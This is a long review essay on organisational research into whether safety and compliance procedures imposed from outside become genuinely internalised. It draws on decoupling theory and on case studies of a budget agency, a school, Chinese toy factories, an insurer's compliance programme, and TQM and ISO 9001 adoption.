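# Whether safety processes adopted under outside pressure become internalised in organisations

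## What it means for an outside requirement to be internalised

In the study of organisations, a practice is internalised when members value it and keep to it without outside pressure. Whether this happens is most uncertain for practices that an organisation did not choose. Laws, customers, insurers and courts oblige firms, hospitals and public agencies to run safety checks, keep quality records, appoint privacy officers and publish risk policies, and companies that build or use artificial intelligence have recently been given similar duties. People in some organisations come to treat the imposed procedure as the normal way to do the job, while those in others file the paperwork and work as before. Outsiders can struggle for years to tell whether a procedure has been internalised.

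Two warehouses might put up the same No Smoking sign in the same week because the fire code demands it. In one, staff stop smoking near the stock, and ten years later a new worker who lights up is told off by colleagues before any manager hears of it. In the other, people smoke by the loading door and the supervisor ignores it, except on the day the fire inspector comes. Both owners have put up the sign, which is the part an insurer can check. The sign is an example from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the article from which much of the later research starts. They observed that organisations need such signs to avoid charges of negligence, whether or not anybody enforces them.

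### Why organisations adopt approved structures and shield the work from them

Meyer and Rowan began by distinguishing an organisation's formal structure from its daily work. Formal structure is the chart of offices and departments, together with the policies, programmes and written procedures. Researchers kept finding that daily work often didn't follow it. Staff broke rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspection systems were too vague to coordinate anyone's work. These findings suggested that the usual explanation of formal structure was incomplete. That explanation, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, held that organisations build such structures because complicated work needs coordination.

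Meyer and Rowan's own explanation starts outside the organisation, with the strong beliefs that modern societies share about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Laws, professional schooling, public opinion and the courts' idea of negligence all support these beliefs. Meyer and Rowan called them myths because people take the worth of a safety department, for example, for granted without waiting for evidence that it prevents accidents. A myth in this sense can still be true, and the department may well prevent accidents.

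An organisation that adopts the approved structure gains legitimacy, whether or not the structure improves its work. Legitimacy means that others accept the organisation as proper and stop questioning its conduct, and it brings funds, customers and a better chance of survival. By contrast, a large employer with no medical facilities for its workers looks negligent to insurers and courts, and pays for it in premiums and liability. Meyer and Rowan also give the example of an econometric forecast that nobody in the firm reads or believes. The forecast reassures investors before a plan goes ahead, and if the plan fails, managers can use it to show that they proceeded prudently.

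An approved structure can conflict with the work, because rules written for everybody fit particular situations badly and rules from different sources contradict each other. An organisation could refuse the rules, but it would lose support. It could follow them rigidly and cut itself off from outside dealings, but this would soon disappoint everyone who needs it to function. It could admit that its structure does not suit its work, or promise to reform, but either would concede that the present structure is not valid. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations mostly keep the structure and loosen its control over the work. Managers delegate to professionals and do not look closely. They set goals that nobody can fail, so a hospital promises to treat patients rather than cure them. Organisations do not collect data on results, inspection becomes a ritual, and colleagues coordinate the work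 among themselves.

Decoupling is a lasting gap between an organisation's formal policy and what its members do. Ceremonial conformity creates this gap when an organisation adopts a structure for the approval it brings, with little effect on the work. Symbolic compliance refers to the policies, officers and records that an organisation offers as evidence that it obeys a law, whether or not its conduct changes. Recoupling is the later closing of the gap between policy and practice.

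Meyer and Rowan argued that such an arrangement survives because few people examine it closely. Inside the organisation, members assume that their colleagues are competent and honest, avoid awkward questions, and overlook anomalies. Outside it, accrediting bodies, trustees and government agencies accept credentials and vague goals at face value. Meyer and Rowan called this the logic of confidence and good faith, and it takes the place of the inspection used elsewhere. Inspecting people's work publicly suggests that somebody might not be doing the job properly, which lowers morale, and it may uncover things that damage the organisation's legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan therefore predicted that organisations whose standing rests most on approved structures will try hardest to minimise inspection. If they were right, the organisations with the most impressive paperwork may also have the least evidence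 of how their work is actually done.

They did not regard this as fraud. People who commit themselves to keeping up appearances also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, and they took no position in the article on whether society gains or loses. They also limited the argument, because structure and work stay close together where customers can judge the output for themselves. Buyers can inspect a car in a way that nobody can inspect a school leaver. Safety work is probably more like schooling than car manufacturing, because its product is the absence of accidents.

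The article relied on illustrative examples and reported no data of its own. Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017), in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, review four decades of later evidence. Brunsson and Olsen (1993) found that when Swedish Rail adopted a radical reform, managers expected near chaos but then discovered that the trains and the operational supervisors had carried on almost undisturbed. Westphal and Zajac (1997) studied companies that introduced long-term pay plans for their chief executives. Late adopters, who were responding more to outside pressure than to their own needs, were less likely than early adopters to put the plans into effect. This finding is the closest to the question here because it links pressure at the time of adoption to a later gap between policy and practice.

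Boxenbaum and Jonsson read the original theory as describing a conscious disconnection, but gaps can also open without anybody intending them. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and around 17 multinational corporations, and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where responses developed locally, without coordination across the firm, they could be deliberate or unplanned. Money and training may close a gap that comes from confusion, but will do much less about one that somebody maintains on purpose.

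### Doing a practice and valuing it

A worker can follow a procedure exactly and still think it a waste of time. The standard terms for this distinction come from research on multinational companies, where a headquarters orders its foreign subsidiaries to adopt a practice and then has to judge from a distance whether they have. Kostova and Roth (2002), in *Adoption of an organizational practice by subsidiaries of multinational corporations*, divided adoption into implementation and internalisation. They used data from 534 managers and 3,238 other employees at 104 subsidiary locations in ten countries. Employees implement a practice when they do what it prescribes, whatever they think of it, and an observer can see this in their behaviour. Internalisation concerns what the practice means to them. In Kostova's earlier formulation (1999), employees who have internalised a practice see its value,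 and it becomes part of their identity as members of the organisation.

Implementation and internalisation can vary separately, so a subsidiary may be high on both, low on both, or high on only one. Kostova and Roth call implementing a practice without believing in it ceremonial adoption. The term is easily confused with Meyer and Rowan's ceremonial conformity, in which the work itself hardly changes. A nurse who completes every line of a checklist she despises is implementing it, but a ward that fills in the whole week's checklists on Friday afternoon is not. Staff may also sincerely approve of a safety check but never have time to do it.

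Later surveys support the distinction. Ahlvik and Björkman's *Towards explaining subsidiary implementation, integration, and internalization of MNC headquarters HRM practices* studied 105 subsidiaries of 11 Nordic corporations and found that implementation and internalisation were distinct dimensions. *Practice adoption in MNCS*, by Kunisch, Leicht-Deobald and colleagues (2026), surveyed 130 managers in one company based in Switzerland, whose headquarters had issued 24 practices to its subsidiaries, including a financial reporting procedure and a customer database. For implementation, the managers rated statements such as whether the practice was fully operational. For internalisation, they rated whether they really cared about it and would put in more effort than the job normally demands. Formal written rules were related mainly to implementation. Internalisation depended more on how managers'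 confidence in their own abilities combined with circumstances such as personal ties to headquarters and the kind of practice involved.

If that holds more widely, written and enforced rules, the tool outsiders use first, have more effect on whether people carry out a practice, which outsiders can already see, than on whether they value it. But the evidence comes from managers at one firm, who rated themselves in the spring of 2013. A survey at a single point in time can distinguish doing something from valuing it, but can't show whether people who do it for long enough come to value it.

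### Faithful practice that misses its purpose

An organisation can faithfully follow a practice that does little for its stated purpose. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, called this means-ends decoupling. They argued that researchers had neglected it and focused on organisations that do not follow their own policies, although means-ends decoupling is more common and more consequential. They expected it where nobody can easily see how an activity relates to its result, but outsiders still press for monitoring and evaluation. Organisations in that position become more complex internally, reform themselves perpetually, and often divert resources from their main goals.

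A companion study found both gaps in one population. In *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities in the San Francisco Bay Area about strategic planning, a business technique that funders often made a condition of funding. Of the 200 charities, 93 had a plan or were drafting their first. Some of these plans had little effect on what the charity did. Others became part of the charity's routine but were only loosely connected to its purpose.

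Auditing is a more unsettling example because internalisation succeeds. Bromley and colleagues draw on Michael Power's 1997 account of how audits spread through organisations. In that account, organisations do carry out the audits, and they set up committees and officers to handle them. Employees absorb the values of auditing to the point of supplying the information it calls for even when this has no link to performance, or harms it. Wijen (2014), as summarised by Boxenbaum and Jonsson, went further, arguing that in fields where causes are hard to trace, strict compliance can itself defeat the purpose because rigid rules remove the flexibility that the purpose requires.

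Internalisation and effectiveness need separate evidence, because a hospital's staff may be committed to using a form that prevents no infections. Research on corporate social responsibility faces the same problem. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues for shifting attention from whether companies carry out their programmes to what the programmes do for society and the environment.

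### Safety culture and the difficulty of measuring it

In dangerous industries, what a regulator hopes to produce is usually called safety culture, meaning the shared beliefs and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk when safety competes with other aims. Safety culture is broader than the internalisation of any one practice, since a crew may be committed to its pre-flight checklist and still punish a colleague who reports a near miss.

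This definition explains much of why internalisation is hard to measure. Safety culture can be seen when safety conflicts with another goal, but on most days there is no conflict, or people settle it in a conversation that nobody records. Serious accidents are too rare to be a useful measure for a single organisation, and a year without one may reflect good habits or luck. A rise in incident reports is also ambiguous, because it may mean more danger or more willingness to speak up. Observers can watch people at work, but people tend to behave better when they know they are being watched.

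The remaining method is the questionnaire, but respondents have usually sat through the training and know the approved reply. Informants disagree even on plainer matters than belief. Kunisch and colleagues asked subsidiary managers and people at headquarters to rate the extent of written procedures and how strictly the company enforced them. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.19. The researchers count this as support for their measure because the correlation was positive and statistically significant, but one set of ratings accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the other. Public declarations may be misleading. Fiss and Zajac (2006), cited by Boxenbaum and Jonsson, found that the organisations that did not carry out a change proclaimed it most fervently.

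### What time does to a paper rule

Suppose an organisation adopts a safety process under outside pressure and at first changes little. There are two competing expectations about how it will change over the next ten years.

On the first view, what people do gradually comes to match the written requirement. Repetition turns an irritating step into a habit, and then leaving it out feels wrong. Training supplies reasons that the original order did not. As staff turn over, the newcomers have never known the job without the procedure. Some of them are hired to run it, which may matter most. Edelman (1992), in Boxenbaum and Jonsson's summary, studied organisations that had set up equal-employment offices largely for show. The people hired into those offices tried to fulfil their mandate anyway, and in time the offices affected practice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson write that most people refuse to see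 themselves as ceremonial props. Tilcsik's study of a government agency, discussed in the next section, follows such a change from the inside. Rankings can work in a similar way. American law schools at first thought it acceptable to distance themselves from rankings, but Sauder and Espeland (2009) found that the schools' members gradually came to police their own behaviour by them.

The second expectation is that adopting a requirement on paper protects existing practice from change. Outsiders see the document and stop pressing, and the compliance office deals with the requirement so that nobody else has to think about it. MacLean and Behnam (2010) described a company that had decoupled its compliance programme from the way it actually sold its products. The programme gave the firm what they called a legitimacy façade, behind which unsound selling spread until outsiders noticed and the firm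 lost the legitimacy it had been trying to keep. On this view the programme was worse than none, since an organisation without one might have drawn attention sooner. The façade can become more entrenched if courts begin to accept companies' own symbols as proof of compliance, a process known as legal endogeneity, which is discussed later with corporate privacy programmes.

An organisation that internalises a requirement and one that complies only on paper can both begin by hiring a compliance officer. The difference lies in whether the officer can influence the work and who else cares about the requirement. The studies in Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review suggest this. Decoupling, a gap between formal policy and actual practice, was least likely where powerful and committed people cared about implementation. It was more frequent where top executives had enough power over their boards to resist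 outside demands. Companies were reluctant to decouple where a close relationship with government made detection more likely. These findings mostly concern whether a gap exists, and only indirectly whether it closes, but they give little reason to think that time alone will close it. Ready agreement is not in itself a good sign either. Gondo and Amis (2013) argued that when the language around a practice is already familiar and accepted, people may think about the practice so little that they unintentionally fail to carry it out.

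### Four tests

Nobody can observe directly whether people value a practice, but it is easier to observe what they do when the ordinary reasons for complying weaken. Four situations of this kind recur in the research on imposed processes.

1. Does the practice last when the pressure ends? A law lapses, a customer drops its demand, a funded programme runs out of money. If people carry on, something other than the pressure is keeping them at it. That something may be inertia, or the expense of taking a system out, so conduct several years later is better evidence than conduct the following month.
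2. Does it hold when nobody is watching? The useful comparison sets what people do in front of a known inspector against what they do when they believe themselves unobserved. A large difference means that they have learned what the rule is and when it counts.
3. Does it survive a conflict with money or speed? A process that costs nothing on a slow afternoon may cost a contract the next morning. The informative cases are those in which somebody delayed, spent or refused because of the process, and also those in which somebody waived it.
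4. Does it go beyond what the rule requires? Staff who understand the purpose of a check will sometimes extend it to a hazard that the rule's authors missed. Extra documents are poor evidence here, since an organisation in search of approval has every reason to produce them.

The conflict with money or speed is probably the most telling test, because it shows what the organisation will give up to keep the practice. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, since the organisation holds any records and may have kept none. Results can be mixed. A practice may outlast the law that required it on the day shift but lapse at night, or it may survive a deadline because one manager insisted. An organisation could also do well on all four tests with a process that achieves nothing, so answering the means-ends question requires evidence about outcomes as well.

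A certificate by itself passes none of the four tests. An organisation gets one when an assessor finds that it meets a standard. During the assessment, the organisation is still under pressure because the certificate is at stake, and the staff know that the assessor is there. The visit seldom forces anyone to choose between the standard and a delivery date. The assessor checks only whether the organisation meets the standard, so anything people do beyond it doesn't affect the result. A policy document is even weaker evidence, as it shows only what somebody wrote and somebody else approved. Both can still benefit a company financially. Westphal and Zajac (1998), also cited in Boxenbaum and Jonsson's review, found that companies' market value rose when they adopted an approved practice, whether or not they implemented it. A certificate may still have done some good if the effort to win it put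 a person in post with the time and authority to change the work, but the evidence for that would be in the work itself.

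## A budget office, a school and toy factories where paper rules became practice

People's memories of how they worked five years ago are poor evidence of whether a paper rule has become a practice. Egels-Zandén (2014) found in *Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct* that most research on the labour codes companies impose on their suppliers relied on such memories. A few researchers have instead stayed with one organisation for a long time, or returned to the same organisations after several years.

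### Staff hired to run a procedure for show

Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) follows a government agency in a post-Communist country. On paper, the agency set its budget by a formal procedure of the kind outsiders expected of a modern public body. In practice, senior officials still divided the money at their own discretion. They preferred the old way of working and kept the new procedure for appearances.

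The agency still needed people to carry out the procedure, so it recruited staff who could produce calculations and documents that looked right. These recruits believed that the formal procedure was the proper way to allocate public money and that discretion needed justifying. As their numbers grew and some of them gained a say over the budget, the procedure that had been run for show began to determine where the money went.

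Tilcsik attributes the change to who worked in the organisation (demography) and what they believed about how it should be run (ideology). The leaders had adopted the procedure to protect their discretion, and none of them had planned to implement it, but the people they hired to staff it took that discretion away.

Staff turnover can close a gap in this way even if none of the original officials change their minds. It requires only that newcomers believe in the rule and that the organisation promotes them, whereas internalisation is usually understood to mean that people come to believe in a rule after following it for long enough. Turnover probably works slowly, at the pace of hiring and retirement, and it may not work at all where compliance staff sit in a separate office from which nobody is promoted into management.

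Measures adopted for show do sometimes become practice. Egels-Zandén cites a 1991 field study by Dent in which accounting activities that began as ceremony gradually changed an organisation's language and rituals, until accounting had a strong place in senior management's culture and affected what the organisation did. Egels-Zandén also summarises Kelly and Dobbin (1998), who describe a sequence in which outside pressure and inside belief both mattered. American employers at first responded to anti-discrimination law ceremonially. Stronger federal enforcement then led them to hire specialists, who over time brought practice into line with the formal structure.

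Of the organisations discussed here, the budget agency comes closest to internalisation, because the pressure to follow the procedure came from its own staff. Still, saying that the agency internalised the procedure is shorthand for saying that some members valued it and gained the power to make others follow it. Older officials who lost the argument may have complied because their colleagues had more power.

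### A principal who enforced the rules

Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) reports on two years of observation in an urban elementary school in the United States. The myth, in Meyer and Rowan's sense, was accountability, the idea that schools and teachers should answer for their work against common standards. The school had professed accountability while teachers ran their classrooms largely as they saw fit. Then outside pressure for accountability increased, and the school recruited a new principal who enforced it by monitoring classrooms and pressing teachers to work in standard ways.

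Practice came to match policy, and the teachers called the result turmoil. Experienced staff no longer knew what counted as doing their job well, and many of them turned against the principal. Meyer and Rowan had expected inspection to cause some harm of this kind. The teachers in Hallett's school had also built their routines and their sense of competence on the earlier loose link between policy and practice.

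This kind of change could be called forced recoupling, because the gap between policy and practice closes when somebody with authority checks the work and insists. The teachers now did more of what the policy prescribed, but many resented it, which in Kostova and Roth's terms is implementation without internalisation. Without internalisation, the practice depends on the enforcer. If the principal leaves or the district loses interest, teachers have good reason to go back to the old arrangement.

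Forced recoupling might still lead to internalisation later. Teachers who can't bear the new regime leave, the principal hires replacements who accept it, and after some years the school may come to resemble the budget agency. Two years is too short to see whether that happens.

Enforcement can also change what evaluators see while changing little of the everyday work. *Instantiated Recoupling in Principals' Enactment of Teacher Evaluations* (Duncan and Everitt, 2022) examines how school principals carried out state-mandated teacher evaluations. To relieve the stress that the evaluations caused, principals often let teachers stage the observed lesson, and sometimes helped them do it. Teachers followed district policy during the formal evaluation but taught differently in their everyday lessons. An evaluator who relied on the observed lesson would conclude that practice fully matched policy.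 Unlike the principal in Hallett's school, who acted as the enforcer, these principals protected their staff from a rule they were supposed to apply.

### Four toy factories in 2004 and 2009

Egels-Zandén studied toy factories in Guangdong, in southern China, that supplied the Swedish retailers Top Toy, Brio and Coop, among others. The retailers' codes of conduct required suppliers to respect limits on working hours, pay at least the minimum wage and meet other labour standards. Suppliers had a motive to comply only on paper, because the standards raised their costs and orders depended on passing audits.

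The first round of interviews, in 2004, covered nine suppliers. A Hong Kong labour group interviewed workers from nine suppliers to the Swedish market for *Easy to manage*, a report by the Swedish campaigning organisations SwedWatch and Fair Trade Center. The group found that 14-hour days, seven days a week, were not unusual in that year's peak season. In 2009 Egels-Zandén went back to four of the nine.

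Auditors usually interview workers on the factory premises, where managers know who is talking. In both rounds of this study, experienced local interviewers approached workers outside the factories, without warning and without the employer's knowledge, and promised them anonymity. They spoke to more than 100 workers in each round, for about 20 minutes each, and asked factual questions about hours, pay and contracts. This method comes close to testing what factories do when nobody is watching. It was also risky for the interviewers. At the end of the 2009 round, one factory reported the interviewing organisation to the Chinese authorities, who searched its office and threatened to close it.

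Egels-Zandén judged the factories on eight requirements that appeared both in the codes and in Chinese labour law. The table shows how many of the four factories met each one.

| Requirement | 2004 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on working hours | 0 | 0 |
| No more than six working days a week | 0 | 4 |
| Minimum wage | 1 | 4 |
| Overtime pay | 2 | 4 |
| Health and safety education | 0 | 4 |
| No workers under 16 | 4 | 4 |
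| Copy of employment contract | 3 | 4 |
| Pension and accident insurance | 1 | 2 |

These counts understate some of the improvements. The legal minimum wage rose from about 40 to about 100 euros a month between the two rounds, so the factories met a much higher standard in 2009 than three of them had failed to meet in 2004. Working hours broke the code in both years, but the peak-season working week fell from 80–100 hours to 63–66 at three factories and 76 at the fourth.

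Other details are less encouraging. All four factories provided safety education in 2009, but some workers wore protective equipment only during audits. One factory gave social insurance to supervisors but not to production workers. Cheating had become less systematic but had not disappeared. In 2004, three of the four factories told workers what to say to auditors and paid them for the right answers. In 2009, only one did. But a factory that had used no such tricks in 2004 was forging time cards by 2009 to hide excessive overtime. Another had stopped coaching workers and hiding some of them from auditors, but had begun letting people take piece-rate work home at night, where auditors would not see it.

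### Why the factories changed

Egels-Zandén looked for signs that managers, newly hired staff or workers had adopted the codes as their own and driven the improvements from inside, and found few if any. Outside pressure explained more of the improvement. Top Toy doubled the number of people working on supplier audits, and Coop began to combine announced and unannounced visits. An industry body, ICTI CARE, started certifying toy factories in 2004, and by 2009 all four factories held its certificate. Many international retailers had committed to buying only from factories in the programme, so a supplier could no longer expect to escape one buyer's demands by selling to another.

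Buyers and auditors, who had come to assume that factories would cheat, also started punishing attempts to deceive them, often more severely than breaches of the code itself. A factory that admitted to too much overtime might keep the contract while it improved, but one that forged time cards risked losing the buyer's trust altogether. Repeated checks probably do little if they reward good paperwork, because the factory then gets more practice at producing it.

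The limits on overtime were the only requirement that no factory met, and they conflicted most directly with the buyers' other demands. Factory managers said that buyers often changed delivery dates and order sizes, fined them for late delivery, and put punctual delivery ahead of the overtime limits when the two clashed. Buyers had also forced down the prices they paid between 2004 and 2009, while the factories bore the cost of better conditions. ICTI CARE's rules covered the treatment of workers but not prices or deadlines. The codes therefore failed the test of conflict with money or speed in the busy months, and the retailers that wrote them were partly responsible.

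Some of the improvement might have happened without the codes. Chinese labour law became stricter, and by 2009 Guangdong had a labour shortage, so factories had to offer better conditions to keep workers. Workers at one factory with 700 employees said about ten people left every day, a rate that would replace the whole workforce in about three months. Egels-Zandén calls change from such causes "accidental" recoupling, because practice moved towards the policy for reasons unrelated to it.

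In the budget agency, turnover brought in people who believed in the procedure and stayed long enough to gain influence. On the factory floor, workers left too quickly for habit or training to have much effect, but the threat of their leaving put pressure on managers. High turnover by itself is therefore no sign that a practice will become established.

Bartley and Zhang (2012), whom Egels-Zandén quotes, studied another Guangdong toy factory, which had begun to improve conditions after it joined ICTI CARE. According to the owner, managers had coached workers to give auditors false answers about their rights. The coaching unintentionally taught the workers what conditions they should have had, and they began to ask for them. "It becomes real if a company fakes [it for] a long time," the owner said. As in the budget agency, keeping up the pretence gave people inside the organisation knowledge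 that they could use against it. But this is one owner's account of one factory, and three of the four factories that Egels-Zandén followed had also coached workers in 2004, without any clear sign of the same effect.

### A compliance programme that hid misconduct

A process kept for show can also make conduct worse. MacLean and Behnam (2010), in *The Dangers of Decoupling*, traced this at a large American financial services company in the life insurance business. Its compliance programme served as a façade for unsound selling, and deceiving customers became an ordinary part of the work.

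A later survey by MacLean, Litzky and Holderness, *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, gives a clearer picture of the effect on employees. It questioned 182 professionals in pharmaceuticals and financial services. Decoupled ethics programmes were associated with doubts among employees about the programme's legitimacy, a sense that the employer had broken an unwritten bargain, cynicism about the organisation, and unethical behaviour. The direction of cause is uncertain, since already cynical employees may be quicker to call an ethics programme a sham. Still, the pattern fits the insurance case, and it suggests a harm that gets little attention in the original theory of decoupling. Staff can usually see the gap between policy and practice better than outsiders can. If they conclude that management doesn't mean what it says about ethics, they will start out trusting the next programme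 less.

The budget agency and the insurer both began with a formal process that was separate from the real work, but they then moved in opposite directions. One likely reason is that the agency's procedure took discretion away from senior officials but gave a growing group of their colleagues more influence as it took hold, whereas a compliance programme with real force would have had to stop sales at the insurer. *Coupling Labor Codes of Conduct and Supplier Labor Practices* makes the related argument that internal structures affect how far practice in factories follows a code, especially where the code competes with incentives to produce more. The working hours in Guangdong fit this too.

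The people hired to run the process may be the other part of the explanation. Tilcsik's recruits worked on the budget itself, so they were close to the decisions they later influenced. A compliance department cut off from sales lacks that access. Turnover can then weaken the rule, because newcomers to the sales force learn the job from colleagues who already treat deception as normal.

### How far a few organisations can be trusted as evidence

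Close study of a single organisation can show the order in which things happened. Tilcsik's study of one agency shows that a procedure adopted for appearances can become the real one, and it gives a believable account of how. This one example is enough to refute the claim that deliberate decoupling of rules from practice always lasts, but it can't show how often such gaps close. Researchers tend to write up organisations in which something striking happened, so an agency whose ritual budget stayed a ritual for 20 years is less likely to be written up.

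To indicate how often factories improve, Egels-Zandén cites a much larger study by Locke and colleagues (2007), which used the sportswear company Nike's ratings of 800 supplier factories in 51 countries. Over time, almost half did not change, 36% got worse and only about a fifth got better, even though Nike was known for investing heavily in its code and audits. The ratings came from Nike's own auditors, whom factories could have deceived in the same ways that the Guangdong interviews uncovered.

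Retailers had nominated the original nine toy factories as their best suppliers. Egels-Zandén chose this favourable setting on purpose, reasoning that if the best factories broke the codes in 2004, ordinary ones probably did too. The same choice makes the improvement found in 2009 less encouraging, because the best factories may have improved when others did not. Five of the nine also dropped out between the rounds, for reasons that included restructuring and retailers changing their suppliers. If retailers had been dropping the worst offenders, the remaining factories would look better than the original group. An ICTI CARE representative estimated that the number of toy factories in China fell from roughly 10,000 to fewer than 4,000 over the same years.

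There was also no comparison group of factories without codes, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the audits from that of the labour shortage or the new law. All eight requirements concerned conditions that an outsider can count, such as wages and days worked. Earlier research had found that codes do much less for workers' freedom to organise and bargain, and *Private regulation and trade union rights* argues that codes in their present form have little potential to improve those rights. The 2009 results do not show whether workers could form a union without being punished for it, even in the four factories that improved. That is much harder to establish in a 20-minute interview than it is to check a wage slip.

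## Quality management in American hospitals and in ISO 9001 firms

Research on quality management covers far more organisations than the studies of the budget agency and the toy factories, so it can help show which organisations are likely to change. From the 1980s onwards, thousands of hospitals and firms adopted the same methods, some to reduce mistakes and others under pressure from customers or competitors. Unlike the labour codes in Guangdong, quality management is supposed to pay for itself, so an organisation that adopts it under pressure may later find its own reasons to keep it.

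### What total quality management and ISO 9001 require

Total quality management (TQM) is a management approach in which staff at all levels trace errors and delays to their causes and change the process that produces them. Hospital staff might chart how long patients wait for an X-ray, work out with the porters and radiographers what causes the delays, change one step and measure again. TQM has no single rulebook, but its advocates present it as a system whose parts depend on one another. They would therefore expect little benefit if a hospital charted waiting times without asking the porters about the delays.

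Organisations that practise total quality management (TQM) can compete for prizes. *TQM and Performance* (Corredor and Goñi, 2010) describes the Spanish prizes, which follow the model of the European Foundation for Quality Management. Applicants submit a report, and expert committees score them on leadership, attention to customers, process management and employee involvement. No law in the United States required hospitals to adopt TQM, though accrediting bodies and other hospitals could make a hospital without a quality programme look backward.

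ISO 9001 is more clearly defined. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched the ISO 9000 family of quality standards in 1987, and auditors certify firms against ISO 9001. It covers how a firm manages quality, not how good the product must be. Tarí, Molina-Azorín and colleagues (2020) note in *Internalization of Quality Management Standards*, a review of the research, that firms typically document their processes, keep records and define who is responsible for what. ISO publishes the standard but doesn't issue certificates. A firm hires an independent certification body, whose auditors read the documents, talk to staff and return at intervals to decide whether the firm may keep its certificate.

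Much of the demand for the ISO 9001 certificate comes from customers. Georgiev and Georgiev (2015), in *Motivational Factors for the Adoption of ISO 9001 Standards in Eastern Europe*, list 31 earlier surveys of firms' reasons for getting it. In 26 of them, the main reasons included an outside one, such as the firm's image, and in 13 they included pressure from customers. Japanese companies needed the certificate in the 1990s to keep exporting to Europe. Georgiev and Georgiev write that firms without it had recently become ineligible for most government tenders in Bulgaria. They also cite an estimate from 2000 that implementing the standard cost a firm between $10,000 and $300,000.

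### Early and late adopters among American hospitals

*Customization or Conformity* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) became the standard reference on early and late adoption. It used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 American hospitals to examine what they actually introduced when they said they had adopted total quality management (TQM). Some hospitals chose and altered practices to suit their own problems, which Westphal and colleagues called customisation. Others introduced much the same practices as earlier adopters, which they called conformity.

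Westphal and colleagues built on Meyer and Rowan's argument. When a method is new, nobody outside the hospital expects it and no standard version exists. Managers who adopt it early probably have a problem to solve, and they tailor the method to that problem. As more hospitals adopt the method, a standard version emerges and outsiders begin to look for it. A late adopter can then win approval by using that version, whether or not it suits the work. The researchers therefore predicted that later adopters would conform more closely, and that conformity would bring more legitimacy but less efficiency.

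The results supported the argument. Early adopters customised TQM and gained efficiency, while later adopters gained legitimacy from the standard form.

Contacts between hospitals also mattered, but in opposite ways for early and late adopters. Westphal and colleagues looked at each hospital's alliances with other hospitals and its membership of hospital systems. They expected early adopters to conform less, and late adopters to conform more, if many of their partners had also adopted TQM, and the evidence fitted this. One plausible reason is that in the early years partners could tell a hospital what had and hadn't worked, which helped it tailor its programme, but once a standard version existed, they mainly showed what a respectable programme looked like.

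The finding resembles that of the study of chief executives' pay plans, in which late adopters were less likely to put the plans into effect. But Westphal and colleagues measured conformity, meaning how closely a hospital's quality practices matched those of other adopters, which is different from decoupling. A hospital can copy another's programme exactly and run it every day, while one that tailors its programme may leave out whatever the senior doctors would have disliked. The study provides little evidence on whether nurses and doctors came to value the practices in either kind of hospital.

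It also does not establish how much the quality programmes achieved. Nearly a decade later, Alexander and colleagues (2006) judged in the *Journal of Organizational Behavior* that research had not yet documented the effectiveness of hospitals' quality-improvement work, especially its effect on organisational performance.

### Whether late adopters only want approval

Kennedy and Fiss (2009) argued that, among hospitals adopting TQM, the motives of efficiency and legitimacy went together. This challenges a reading of the hospital study in which sincere organisations adopt first and hypocrites follow. Managers can want both to reduce errors and to be known for reducing them. Each aim may even help the other, since a hospital with a good reputation probably finds it easier to attract doctors and patients. If Kennedy and Fiss are right, a hospital's adoption date is a poor guide to how seriously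 its managers took the method.

The surveys of ISO 9001 firms also suggest that mixed motives are common. In 15 of the 31 surveys that Georgiev and Georgiev list, the main reasons for adopting the standard were both internal, such as better processes, and external. In their own survey of 127 Bulgarian companies, image and competitiveness came first, but better processes and better products also mattered a good deal. Georgiev and Georgiev had expected external reasons to predominate, because Bulgaria adopted the standard late and its firms needed to overcome a reputation for poor goods.

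*The Sequence of Isomorphism* (2021) still offers some support for the older sequence. It compares two surveys on quality management, one in higher education and one in the health sector. Early adopters were more likely to have instrumental reasons (what the method would do for the organisation), while late adopters were more likely to have institutional reasons (what others expected of the organisation). This difference in likelihood is compatible with Kennedy and Fiss's point, because many organisations at either stage may have had both kinds of reason.

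Corredor and Goñi's study helps answer whether late adopters benefit less, which is a separate question from why they adopt. They took 80 Spanish firms that had won a TQM prize between 1997 and 2003 and matched each with nine others of similar size in the same industry. For all 800 firms, they tracked seven financial measures from 1994 to 2006, including return on assets and value added per employee. Following the same firms over time let them control for lasting differences between firms, which a single-year survey can't do.

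The study found no general financial gain from TQM. Early adopters did gain, mostly in the year after the prize, but late adopters did not. The firms that adopted TQM had not performed better than their counterparts beforehand. York and Miree (2004), by contrast, had found that prize-winning firms already performed better before they adopted TQM, which meant that TQM might explain none of their success.

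The late Spanish adopters are hard to dismiss as ceremonial, because committees of experts had examined them and concluded that they practised TQM. Competition is a simpler explanation for the missing profits. The first firm in an industry to reduce its defects can take customers from its rivals, but a firm that does so ten years later may only catch up, even if its products improve just as much. The same may have happened among American hospitals. Low gains among late adopters are therefore weak evidence that their staff adopted the practices only for show.

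The Spanish pioneers also complicate the case for customisation. They gained even though they had all met the criteria of one common model, so adopting early may have an advantage apart from any tailoring. The dates are only approximate, because Corredor and Goñi used the prize as their sign of adoption, and a firm might have practised TQM for years before applying for one.

### Measuring the daily use of ISO 9001

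Tarí and colleagues found more than 800 articles that simply compared ISO 9001-certified firms with uncertified ones, and only 26 that considered how differently certified firms used the standard. If half the certified firms use the standard and half ignore it, the simple comparison averages the two groups together and describes neither accurately.

The 26 articles use "internalisation" in a weaker sense than research on multinational companies does. Allur, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Casadesús (2014), in *Internalization of ISO 9001*, define it as active day-to-day use of the standard's main practices, which is close to what Kostova and Roth call implementation. "Daily use" is a more accurate name for what these researchers measured, although deep and lasting use probably makes people more likely to value the practice.

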